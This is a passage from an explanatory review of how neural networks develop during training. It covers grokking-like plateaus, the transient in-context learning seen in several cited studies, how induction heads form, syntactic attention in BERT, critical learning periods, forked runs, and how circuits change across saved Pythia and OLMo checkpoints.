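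Zucchet and colleagues propose that this misdirected attention also slows learning in the other layers. When the model gets a birthplace wrong, the error signal travels back along the attention connections. If little attention goes to the name, the layers that could store a fact about that person receive a weak signal. The plateau also occurred in a recurrent model without this kind of attention, where the explanation would have to involve some other way of moving information between positions.

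The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The team takes this as support for a statistical explanation, that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out a saddle point, because adding people also weakens the correlation between any one name and its attributes, and in saddle-point theory weaker correlations mean longer plateaus.

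Training on a subset of the people first, then on everyone, shortened the plateau and increased the model's final knowledge when the population was large. The model began giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people when it started learning facts about familiar ones. Most of these experiments used a single seed, though the basic three-phase result came from five seeds and varied little between them.

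### An ability that appears and then fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where the general solution appears early in training and later disappears, whereas in grokking it appears late and stays. Each input contained eight labelled images, mostly of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Since each character kept the same label throughout training, the model could either copy the label from a matching image, which is a form of in-context learning, or memorise the labels in its weights.

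To separate the two strategies, the team replaced the labels in test inputs with 0 and 1, assigned at random each time, so that memorised labels would be useless. The 12-layer model's accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million steps, while earlier researchers had stopped at 500,000, before the peak, and so had seen no decline in this setting.

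Adding layers didn't prevent the decline. Increasing the number of characters slowed it, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop it over the period tested. Varma and colleagues suspect that circuit efficiency explains this too, with in-context learning as the general circuit that weight decay preserves.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer attention-only model with only two labelled images per input. The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It used the label it had learned for the last image during training, but could do so only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. When the team swapped the two labels, the model gave the swapped label at the point in training when its in-context learning was strongest, but gave the label from training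 by the end of the run.

The team located the change by combining layers from different checkpoints. Putting the second layer from the end of training into checkpoints after the initial plateau hardly changed their behaviour, but freezing the first layer at a given checkpoint kept the strategy from changing after that point. First-layer heads that had attended to the previous token came to attend to their own position. The second-layer heads, which had worked as induction heads, stayed much the same and became part of the new strategy.

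The two strategies also help each other. A new model learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but learned quickly when the team gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. Second layers from a run that never rewarded in-context learning also worked, but only if they were taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. In-context learning therefore seems to appear because it is easy to reach on the way to the hybrid strategy.

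### Two explanations for the fading

Singh and colleagues reasoned that the hybrid strategy eventually replaces in-context learning because in-context learning has to match two different images of the same character, which is harder than matching an image to a fixed label. When they retrained the model with identical images instead, in-context learning persisted. With the same change, a 12-layer model showed no sign of a decline in in-context learning by the end of the run.

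Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on the free-energy formula, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained two-layer transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the input, with the rule drawn from a fixed set of M possibilities. A model can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, or memorise the M rules and weigh them against the examples. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but the memorised solution becomes more complex as M grows.

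| Number of rules, M | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Very few | Went straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then memorised |
| 182 to 256 | Ended somewhere in between |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed |

For intermediate M, the free-energy formula favours the simpler solution at first and the more accurate one later. As this explanation requires, the estimated LLC of the memorising solution rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. But the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising once M exceeded 32. The formula also implies that every model should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with many rules never did, and Carroll and colleagues could not establish why.

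The identical-image experiment is compatible with both explanations, because it removes the advantage in loss that would move the model away from in-context learning. Grokking is harder for the free-energy account to explain, because the general solution appears later even though it is simpler and fits the training data equally well. The formula's two main terms would favour that solution from the start. Carroll and colleagues say that its smaller terms might account for the delay.

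### What the last checkpoint would have missed

Researchers with only the finished image model could not have discovered its earlier strategy of copying labels from matching images. That mechanism was gone, so ablation could not have revealed it. The first-layer half of the circuit had changed its function, and the second-layer half was now part of a different strategy. Similarly, a finished regression model with M = 64 behaves like a memoriser, and its answers do not show that it once handled unfamiliar rules better.

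The finished image model did contain one clue to how it had developed. When the team blocked the first layer's influence on the signals that determine where second-layer heads attend, accuracy on a test of the hybrid strategy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (chance is 50%). Yet a one-layer model can learn the hybrid strategy, so this dependence on the first layer looks unnecessary. The checkpoints suggest that it arose because the second layer's heads had developed as part of a two-layer circuit. The dependence may not be purely a leftover from that circuit, though, since the run that never rewarded in-context learning also produced second layers that could support it.

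### How much carries over to language models

These experiments are useful because researchers know what a correct mechanism looks like and can repeat a run with one thing changed, using little compute. But the conditions that make grokking easy to study are unusual. The addition network was trained on each of its 3,830 training pairs 40,000 times, with a weight decay of 1, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only a few times, often with a weight decay of about 0.1. Cleanup by weight decay could therefore be much weaker or slower in a language model.

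This objection applies less to the results on attention, because Gopalani and Hu used neither repeated data nor weight decay. They also checked early checkpoints of real language models. In four Pythia models, the average similarity between internal vectors at different output positions rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This confirms that the early repetition occurs in large models, but it doesn't show that slow attention learning causes their plateaus.

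Closed tasks also leave out the many partial solutions that natural language allows. Varma and colleagues point out that their account of a sharp transition relies on a gap between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Predicting text involves many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies, so similar replacements might occur without any visible jump. Singh and colleagues found that having many classes, some much more common than others, delays the loss of in-context learning. Natural language has both properties, so a language model might keep the ability for its whole training run even if longer training would eventually remove it.

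## Experiments that change training partway

Some of the firmest conclusions about the small models came from interfering with training. For example, Gopalani and Hu shortened a plateau by strengthening attention on the correct inputs. Watching more runs is a poor substitute, because a structure and an ability that share a cause would appear together every time, even if neither causes the other. Researchers have to block the structure or make it form sooner, corrupt the data temporarily, or split one run into several, and then see what happens.

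### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-known coincidence involves induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training to test whether these heads are the main source of in-context learning, which it defines as predicting later parts of a text better than earlier ones.

An induction head usually depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raises the logit for that token.

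To measure in-context learning, the team used a simple score:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, averaged over many texts, is negative when the extra context helps. Early in training the gap was smaller than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it widened to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

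Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models covers only 1% or 2% of training. The loss curve has a small bump there, the only place where it gets steeper instead of flatter. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. During this window, the models also got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

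The learning rate and weight decay had no scheduled changes during this window, and small models trained on other text behaved the same way. But Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, and they suggest a plausible shared cause. A model may learn during this window to pass information from the heads in one layer to the heads in the next, which would make many mechanisms possible at once.

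So they changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see. In the "smeared key" version, each key is a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

new key at j = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1)

The network learns α separately for each head, and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The key for "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" directly, so one head can perform induction without an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now improve and deeper ones might improve sooner, and the experiment found both effects.

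This result counts against the proposed shared cause, because a one-layer model has no second layer to pass information to. It is weaker evidence about induction heads themselves, because smeared keys help with anything that requires knowing the previous token, including common three-token phrases. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that bigger models may also use other mechanisms. In small attention-only models, from the start of the transition to the end of training, removing the heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team had no such ablations for its largest models.

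The flat score after the transition is also weaker evidence than it seems. The loss at token 50 keeps falling, so keeping the gap at 0.4 may require mechanisms that form later.

### Why the heads form suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, analysed how the parts of the circuit form. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label images of characters. Each input contained two labelled images and a third to label, which showed the same character as one of the first two. The labels were random each time, so the model had to use the context. It first learned to pick one of the two labels in the input, and its accuracy stalled at 50% before rising abruptly to 99.99%.

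Their method, clamping, holds some of the network's activations at ideal values from the first step and trains the rest of the network around them. If the output is a product of three unknown quantities, the loss stalls and then drops, as in the two-weight network. If two of the three are already correct, the error in the third shrinks smoothly from the start. A smooth loss curve under clamping therefore suggests that only one component remains to be learned.

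| Held at ideal values | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | Nearly everything | About the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | A drop, less than half as long |
| Finding the correct label | Copying it to the output | Smooth decline |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, quick drop |
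| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer passes on the previous token, the induction head matches the image, and the same head copies the label. They tested this division by changing the data. Adding more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the transition in the full network.

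Although copying developed gradually under clamping, it develops abruptly in normal training, probably because it gets little useful signal until matching starts to work. The team showed this by taking checkpoints from an ordinary run, perfecting the matching step in each one and measuring the remaining loss, which tracks copying alone. That loss changed suddenly. Clamping shows that the abruptness comes from the dependence between the parts. No progress measure could have distinguished this from abruptness inherent in the parts themselves, because it only records what the parts did while they were delaying each other.

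In the same experiment, several second-layer heads became induction heads. Removing any one of them from the finished network had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Networks allowed only one second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem mainly to speed up learning, which ablating the finished network could not have revealed. The model was small enough to train in seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the same three parts may not set the timing in a large language model.

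### Syntactic attention in masked language models

BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, is closer to real language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, 2023) trained new BERT models to test Saphra's suspicion that the heads tracking grammatical relations are leftovers from early training.

They measured syntactic attention by choosing the best attention head for each grammatical relation and counting how often the word it attended to most was the right one. They measured grammatical ability with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where the model should prefer the first. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this fall, and grammatical ability improved sharply a little later. Both jumps remained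 when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

Comparing finished models would have suggested something else. Across 25 public BERT models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar and had no lower loss. The timing pointed to a connection and the comparison between seeds did not, so the team intervened. They trained on

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

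A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The figures below are averages over three seeds.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

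Suppression throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, and it appears to have done more than slow training down. In the table, the suppressed models at 300,000 steps had about the same loss as the ordinary models at 100,000, but scored 62% on grammar instead of 74%. The standard errors are as large as five points, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Encouraging more syntactic attention did not help either. The model's grammatical performance stayed about the same and its loss became much worse, so the heads are useful up to a point and then interfere with something else.

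The improvement from brief suppression, which has attracted attention because it seems to have no drawback, was small and temporary. The loss was 0.02 lower at 100,000 steps, but the difference had disappeared by 300,000, and Chen and colleagues had picked the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at the earlier point. The result is more useful as evidence about competition between strategies. When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000 as the model learned another strategy, which seems to rely on words from further away in the text. Models released from the penalty well before this point recovered the usual jump in syntactic attention, but those released well after it did not. Models released while the alternative was forming did worst on every measure.

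Grammatically related words are often close together and informative about each other, so a penalty on attention between them deprives the model of more than syntax. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. But when they made syntactic attention develop earlier or later, grammatical ability still followed it, which supports their explanation.

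The experiment also only partly answers Saphra's original question. A penalty applied throughout training removes the structure from the finished model as well as from earlier stages, so the experiment can't distinguish a structure the model needed to learn grammar from one it still uses. To tell these apart, researchers would have to start suppressing the structure after the ability has appeared.

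### Class-selective neurons

Researchers have done this for neurons in image classifiers. Many such neurons respond mainly to one class, such as a breed of dog. The usual measure compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, m, with its average for all the others, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A neuron scores 0.5 if it averages 3 for the class it responds to most strongly and 1 for the rest, and it scores 1 if it responds to only one class.

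Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, doubted that networks need to learn class-selective neurons, and that ablating neurons in a trained network could settle the question. They added a selectivity term to the loss, whose coefficient set how strongly training discouraged or encouraged selectivity.

In an 18-layer network, moderately discouraging selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on easier images, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by two points. Encouraging selectivity hurt accuracy even at the weakest setting tried. The researchers also checked whether the same information had moved into combinations of neurons, but the most selective combinations they could find were less selective too.

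*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) investigated why networks develop these neurons by tracking selectivity in a 50-layer classifier. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In the early and middle layers, it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, but it stayed high in the last layers, which have to separate the classes.

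Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Penalising it from the start of training lowered accuracy for as long as the penalty remained, but starting after one to five epochs did little harm. The same penalty applied to all these networks from epoch five onwards, so the difference must come from what happened earlier, mostly in the first epoch. The researchers conclude that class-selective neurons are necessary early in training and that those in the finished network are vestigial.

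The claim that selective neurons are of little use later in training is well supported, at least in these layers, because networks could lose most of their selectivity after the first epoch and still train well. The evidence that they are useful early is mixed. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than late, but at every epoch it did less damage than removing neurons at random. When the team lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20. Missing the early burst of selectivity therefore only slows an ordinary network down, though it apparently can't catch up if a strong penalty also stays in place.

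The penalty's strength also matters, since applying it from the start at a twentieth of the strength made hardly any difference. Strongly encouraging selectivity in the first few epochs was harmful too. This might mean that the network already develops the right amount without intervention, or that any strong extra loss term disrupts a network whose weights are still nearly random. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property would help distinguish these explanations.

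The word "vestigial" also implies that the selective neurons in the finished network are left over from the first epoch, but the evidence here doesn't establish that. Later training could instead keep producing them as a side effect. One could test this by suppressing selectivity with a penalty for a few epochs, then removing the penalty and measuring whether selectivity returns. If it returns to its usual level, the neurons should not be called vestigial.

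### Early damage that lasts

The classifiers recovered from four epochs without selectivity, but networks do not recover from every disruption to training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) borrowed an idea from the study of vision. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye during a certain period after birth never sees normally with that eye, even if the eye itself is healthy afterwards. The team simulated a cataract in a network by shrinking its training images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. After some number of epochs, they restored the sharp images and trained for 160 more.

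If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was clearly worse, with up to three times as many errors. The team also started a 40-epoch period of blur at different points in training. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, midway through the phase when accuracy normally climbs fastest, and almost no harm when it began after accuracy had levelled off.

Networks soon recovered fully from other disturbances, such as upside-down images or shuffled labels at the start of training. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the task. A plausible reason is that a network trained on blurred images learns to process images as if they had no fine detail, and later training builds on what it learned.

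The critical period also appeared at a constant learning rate, so it was not just the result of a falling learning rate, which makes recovery harder by shrinking the network's steps. Deeper networks were more impaired, and *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found the same for networks that receive the two halves of an image through separate pathways. When one half was blurred early in training, neurons came to encode mainly the other half, and still did after the blur was removed.

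Achille and colleagues tried to explain the timing with Fisher information, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the network's output. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, even while accuracy was still rising slowly, and the sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In networks that had trained on blurred images for too long, the last layers held most of this information, and training on sharp images no longer shifted it back to the middle layers. The match is suggestive, but the team did not manipulate Fisher information directly, so their evidence on this point is only correlational.

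The networks were small and saw the same images hundreds of times. The harm is permanent only in the sense that 160 further epochs did not undo it.

### Forked runs

A gentler intervention changes nothing except chance. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each with its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two finished networks, W₁ and W₂:

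barrier = highest error on the line − average error of W₁ and W₂

If both copies get 8% of the images wrong and a network halfway between them gets 90% wrong, as random guessing would with ten classes, the barrier is 82 percentage points. The team treated anything under 2 points as no barrier.

When training forked at the very start, every network except one small digit classifier had a barrier, and the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Forking later made the barrier shrink and then vanish.

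| Network | Images | Barrier gone when the fork comes at |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) |

Copies that fork later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the whole trend. The team checked this on the CIFAR-10 networks by restarting the learning-rate schedule and training every copy for a full-length run, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

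What happens early in training also affects how well sparse networks train. Developers can often delete most of a finished network's weights, but training such a sparse network from scratch is harder. When Frankle and colleagues deleted 83% of ResNet-20's weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained, accuracy ended 3.2 points below that of the full network. Resetting the remaining weights to values from slightly later in training removed the deficit. Sparse networks reached full accuracy only when two forked copies had no barrier between them. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks, adds that linearly connected solutions from the same starting point share a trainable subnetwork.

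The final model is not yet decided at this point. For ResNet-20, step 2,000 comes after about five epochs, while the networks that Achille and colleagues trained on the same images were most vulnerable to blur at around epoch 30. The architectures and settings differ, but a run can evidently stop being sensitive to the order of its data long before it stops being sensitive to changes in the data's content.

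A loss barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they work differently. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, yet averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions may produce a network that performs badly. Researchers therefore also need to compare how the networks behave.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) is the study behind the clusters of text classifiers in Saphra's essay. The classifiers differed only in data order and in the random starting weights of the output layer, yet barriers separated the clusters. Many classifiers did equally well on ordinary test sentences, but sentences designed to expose shortcuts showed that some ignored word order. In this case, the barriers separated classifiers that used different strategies.

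This also limits how far the image results carry over. For these tasks, the outcome of fine-tuning a language model wasn't settled in advance, even though the model had already been through far more training than a forked image classifier. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a finding from one seed may hold only for that seed, particularly when a model is about to acquire an ability.

### What else an intervention changes

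Each of these experiments alters one thing and then lets training continue, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps, so everything the network learns afterwards can differ too. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, the model learned to use distant words instead. Some of its trouble with grammar may come from that change rather than from the missing syntactic attention itself.

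The same problem affects experiments where the intervention doesn't hurt performance. The classifiers that Leavitt and Morcos trained without much selectivity did well, but they may have learned a substitute that ordinary networks never need. The result shows that selectivity is replaceable, but an ordinary network could still be relying on it.

Forcing a component into place can also mislead if the component doesn't fit the rest of the network. Before settling on activations, Singh and colleagues tried giving a new network a finished first layer and training only the second. The network learned very quickly when the first layer came from a run with the same seed, but much more slowly when it came from runs with other seeds, even though those layers did their job equally well. The second layer has to read information from wherever the first layer writes it, and that depends on the starting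 weights. Slow learning may therefore reflect only this mismatch, which is a risk for any study that transplants parameters between checkpoints.

Good controls reduce these problems. The upside-down images and shuffled labels disrupt early training about as thoroughly as blur does, but they had no lasting effect, so disruption alone can't explain the critical period. It also helps to vary the strength and timing of the intervention, and to compare networks at equal loss instead of after an equal number of steps. Measuring soon after the intervention gives the clearest result, because the altered run has had little time to diverge. But an effect seen in the next thousand steps may disappear by the end of training, as the advantage of briefly suppressing syntactic attention did, so checking whether it lasts requires finishing the run.

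## Saved checkpoints of language models

Few research groups can afford to train a language model with billions of parameters even once, let alone repeat the run with one change. Most of what researchers know about how such models develop comes from checkpoints that others saved. They can examine these checkpoints but cannot change the training that produced them.

### What developers have released

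Much of this research uses Pythia, a suite of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. EleutherAI trained every size, up to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same step cannot come from different training data.

Researchers can't tell from a single run per size which events depend on chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore added 45 runs in *PolyPythias*, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Some of the added runs change only the order of the data and others only the starting weights, so researchers can study these two sources of chance separately.

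The public checkpoints of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models cover much longer runs but start later in training. Xu (2026) compared three models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, including OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token.

| Model | Tokens at first public checkpoint after training began | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 300 billion |
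| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion |

OLMoE already has induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so its record can't show how they formed.

Olmo 3 has checkpoints from more stages of training. InfoQ's *Olmo 3 Release Provides Full Transparency into Model Development and Training* (2025) describes checkpoints, data and tools for pretraining and for post-training in reasoning, instruction following and reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from midtraining and from the stage that trains on long documents. Researchers can use the pretraining checkpoints to study how a model learns grammar and facts, and the later ones to study what training on a high concentration of mathematics and code adds, or how a text predictor becomes an assistant. They can also restart training from the end of a major stage on their own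 data.

Willison (2025) points out in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that most models with public weights come without training data or checkpoints, and commercial developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints. The evidence therefore comes mostly from models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

### A preference for the wrong name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification, and they have worked out in detail how some finished models solve it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that, for a period early in training, Pythia models favour "John", the name that appears twice.

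For each prompt, they compared the logits of the two names:

difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name

Accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive difference, so guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of the 160-million-parameter model fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. The 410-million model reached its low of 29.3% at the same step, and the 1-billion model reached 36.3% at step 1,000. The smallest model's loss curve did not show this drop, because its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

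Somebody reading the model's output would not have noticed this either. At step 2,000, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On 98.7% of prompts, the most likely next token was neither name. The accuracy of 31.7% therefore describes a preference between two unlikely answers and does not mean the model usually wrote "John".

To locate the cause, Dahiya and Blondin patched the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5. The replacement came from a prompt with a different second name, such as "Mary and John ... Alice gave a drink to". As a control, they patched in a random vector of the same length. The table gives the average difference between the logits.

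| State at the second "John" | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| From a prompt with another name | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | −0.34 |

Both replacements leave the model with almost no preference between the two names. The information stored at the second "John" therefore pushes the model towards the wrong name at step 2,000 and towards the right one at the end of training. A random vector works as well as a real one, so the effect comes from removing that information rather than from adding another name. Random replacements at three other positions also change the preference, but none of these effects reverses sign during training.

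### Copying first, suppression later

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for attention heads responsible for the wrong preference. They replaced heads one at a time in the step-2,000 model and kept the 21 of 144 whose replacement helped the correct name. On prompts with new names and new sentence patterns, they replaced the output of all 21 heads with its average over prompts without a repeated name, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. In a separate comparison, replacing the same heads raised it by 1.09, while replacing any of 200 sets of similar heads raised it by no more than 0.06.

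These heads copy names. When the researchers replaced only what the heads read at the first "John" with information about the other name, the logit for "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit for the other name rose by 2.3. Heads that merely responded to repetition would not have shifted the logits toward the other name.

In the finished model, another head does the most to favour the correct name, by lowering the logit of the repeated one. It hardly did this at step 2,000, when it gave the second "John" only 0.9% of its attention from the end of the prompt. That share rose to 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Removing the head from the finished model cut the average logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

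In the most informative experiment, Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final parameters into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged. They did this at three model sizes, using the corresponding head in each.

| | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| With the transplanted head | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
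| At the end of training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Accuracy with the transplant | 69% | 89% | 81% |

The transplanted head reads the early model's residual stream, so it could work only if that model had already marked the repeated name in a form the head could use. The early model therefore lacked the ability at least partly because it had no component that acted on this information. The transplant restored only part of the ability, which shows that other components also had to develop.

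Analyzing only the finished model would not have revealed the harmful copying, because by the end of training, replacing the same 21 heads no longer gave a consistent improvement. A further test suggested that the heads had become helpful. This is one of the clearest examples of a language model component changing its role during training.

The drop in accuracy has replicated better than its explanation, which involves copying heads. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine PolyPythias runs that Dahiya and Blondin tested, with lows between 14.7% and 36.3% and an average of 27.7%. They examined the copying heads in only one other run of the 160-million-parameter model. Replacing those heads raised the logit difference by just 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.362, and replacing some sets of similar heads raised it nearly as much. In OLMo 1B, accuracy at an early checkpoint was 43.7%. Disrupting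 the second name at that checkpoint raised the logit difference by only 0.04, whereas doing so at the end of training reduced it by 5.1.

It is also unclear why copying develops first. Perhaps a model can't learn to suppress a name until something else promotes it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern on the same task that would fit this idea. At some checkpoints, the middle layers of Pythia models favoured the answer more strongly than the final output did, and the heads that suppress a favoured name generally strengthened as this gap grew and weakened as it shrank. But the researchers observed these checkpoints without manipulating training, so they could not establish that the gap caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing the data, or intervening during training, to alter how copying develops, then measuring the effect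 on suppression.

### What language models learn first

Language models first learn how common each word is. In the runs that Fehlauer and colleagues compared, this phase ended at about step 256. A grammar test gave similar results. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models pairs of phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred "is" after the first phrase and "are" after the second.

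At steps 256 and 512, the models always ranked the singular verb higher, so they got fewer than 2% of pairs right. A model that used only the frequency of each verb would also rank the same verb higher every time. By step 2,000, the median accuracy over ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model was 96.9%. This fits van der Wal and colleagues' finding that models acquire most of their linguistic knowledge by a point between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

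Mechanisms also appear in a fairly regular order. Xu tracked induction heads and attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo, induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. The two kinds of head therefore do not come from a single transition. Sinks appeared first in layers nearer the middle of the network rather than spreading up from the bottom, and the first two layers had none at any checkpoint Xu examined.

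Some of these events happen at similar times in different training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that in the smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million parameters, heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same checkpoints with every seed.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks across the Pythia family and found that abilities tended to improve fastest after similar numbers of tokens in small and large models. However, all these models read the same batches in the same order, which could account for some of the agreement. Researchers can check this with PolyPythias, which includes runs that changed only the data order. For example, the preference for the wrong name appeared in all three of the tested runs of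 this kind, so it does not depend on one particular sequence of batches.

### Stable behaviour, changing circuits

The components that perform a task can still change after a model has learned it. Tigges and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification kept the same overall algorithm while individual attention heads changed. Circuits in larger models were more stable, but some circuits changed considerably even late in training.

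Xu compared the heads in an induction circuit when it formed with those in it at the end of training. Only about a third of all these heads were in the circuit at both times. Some early induction heads turned into attention sinks, and ablating them no longer did much harm. Others turned into heads that detect repeated tokens, and the model still needed them. A head can therefore stop passing Xu's attention test for membership in the circuit and still contribute to induction.

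Yao and colleagues looked more closely at the neurons that handle grammatical number. They defined G as the average logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by the other verb's. They then tested a set of neurons in two ways:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

For G_average, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, and for G_swapped, with the activations from the other phrase in the pair. G_other is the same log ratio when the model reads the other phrase, so swapping scores 100% if it has the same effect as changing "key" to "keys".

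The researchers ranked the neurons that were active at the subject and found the smallest set that scored at least 50% on both tests. In most runs, this set shrank until about halfway through training while accuracy changed little. The decline was uneven. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These sets mostly contained the same neurons, however.

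The heads that carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb also changed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of this information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the relevant neurons switched to the new head too. No model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

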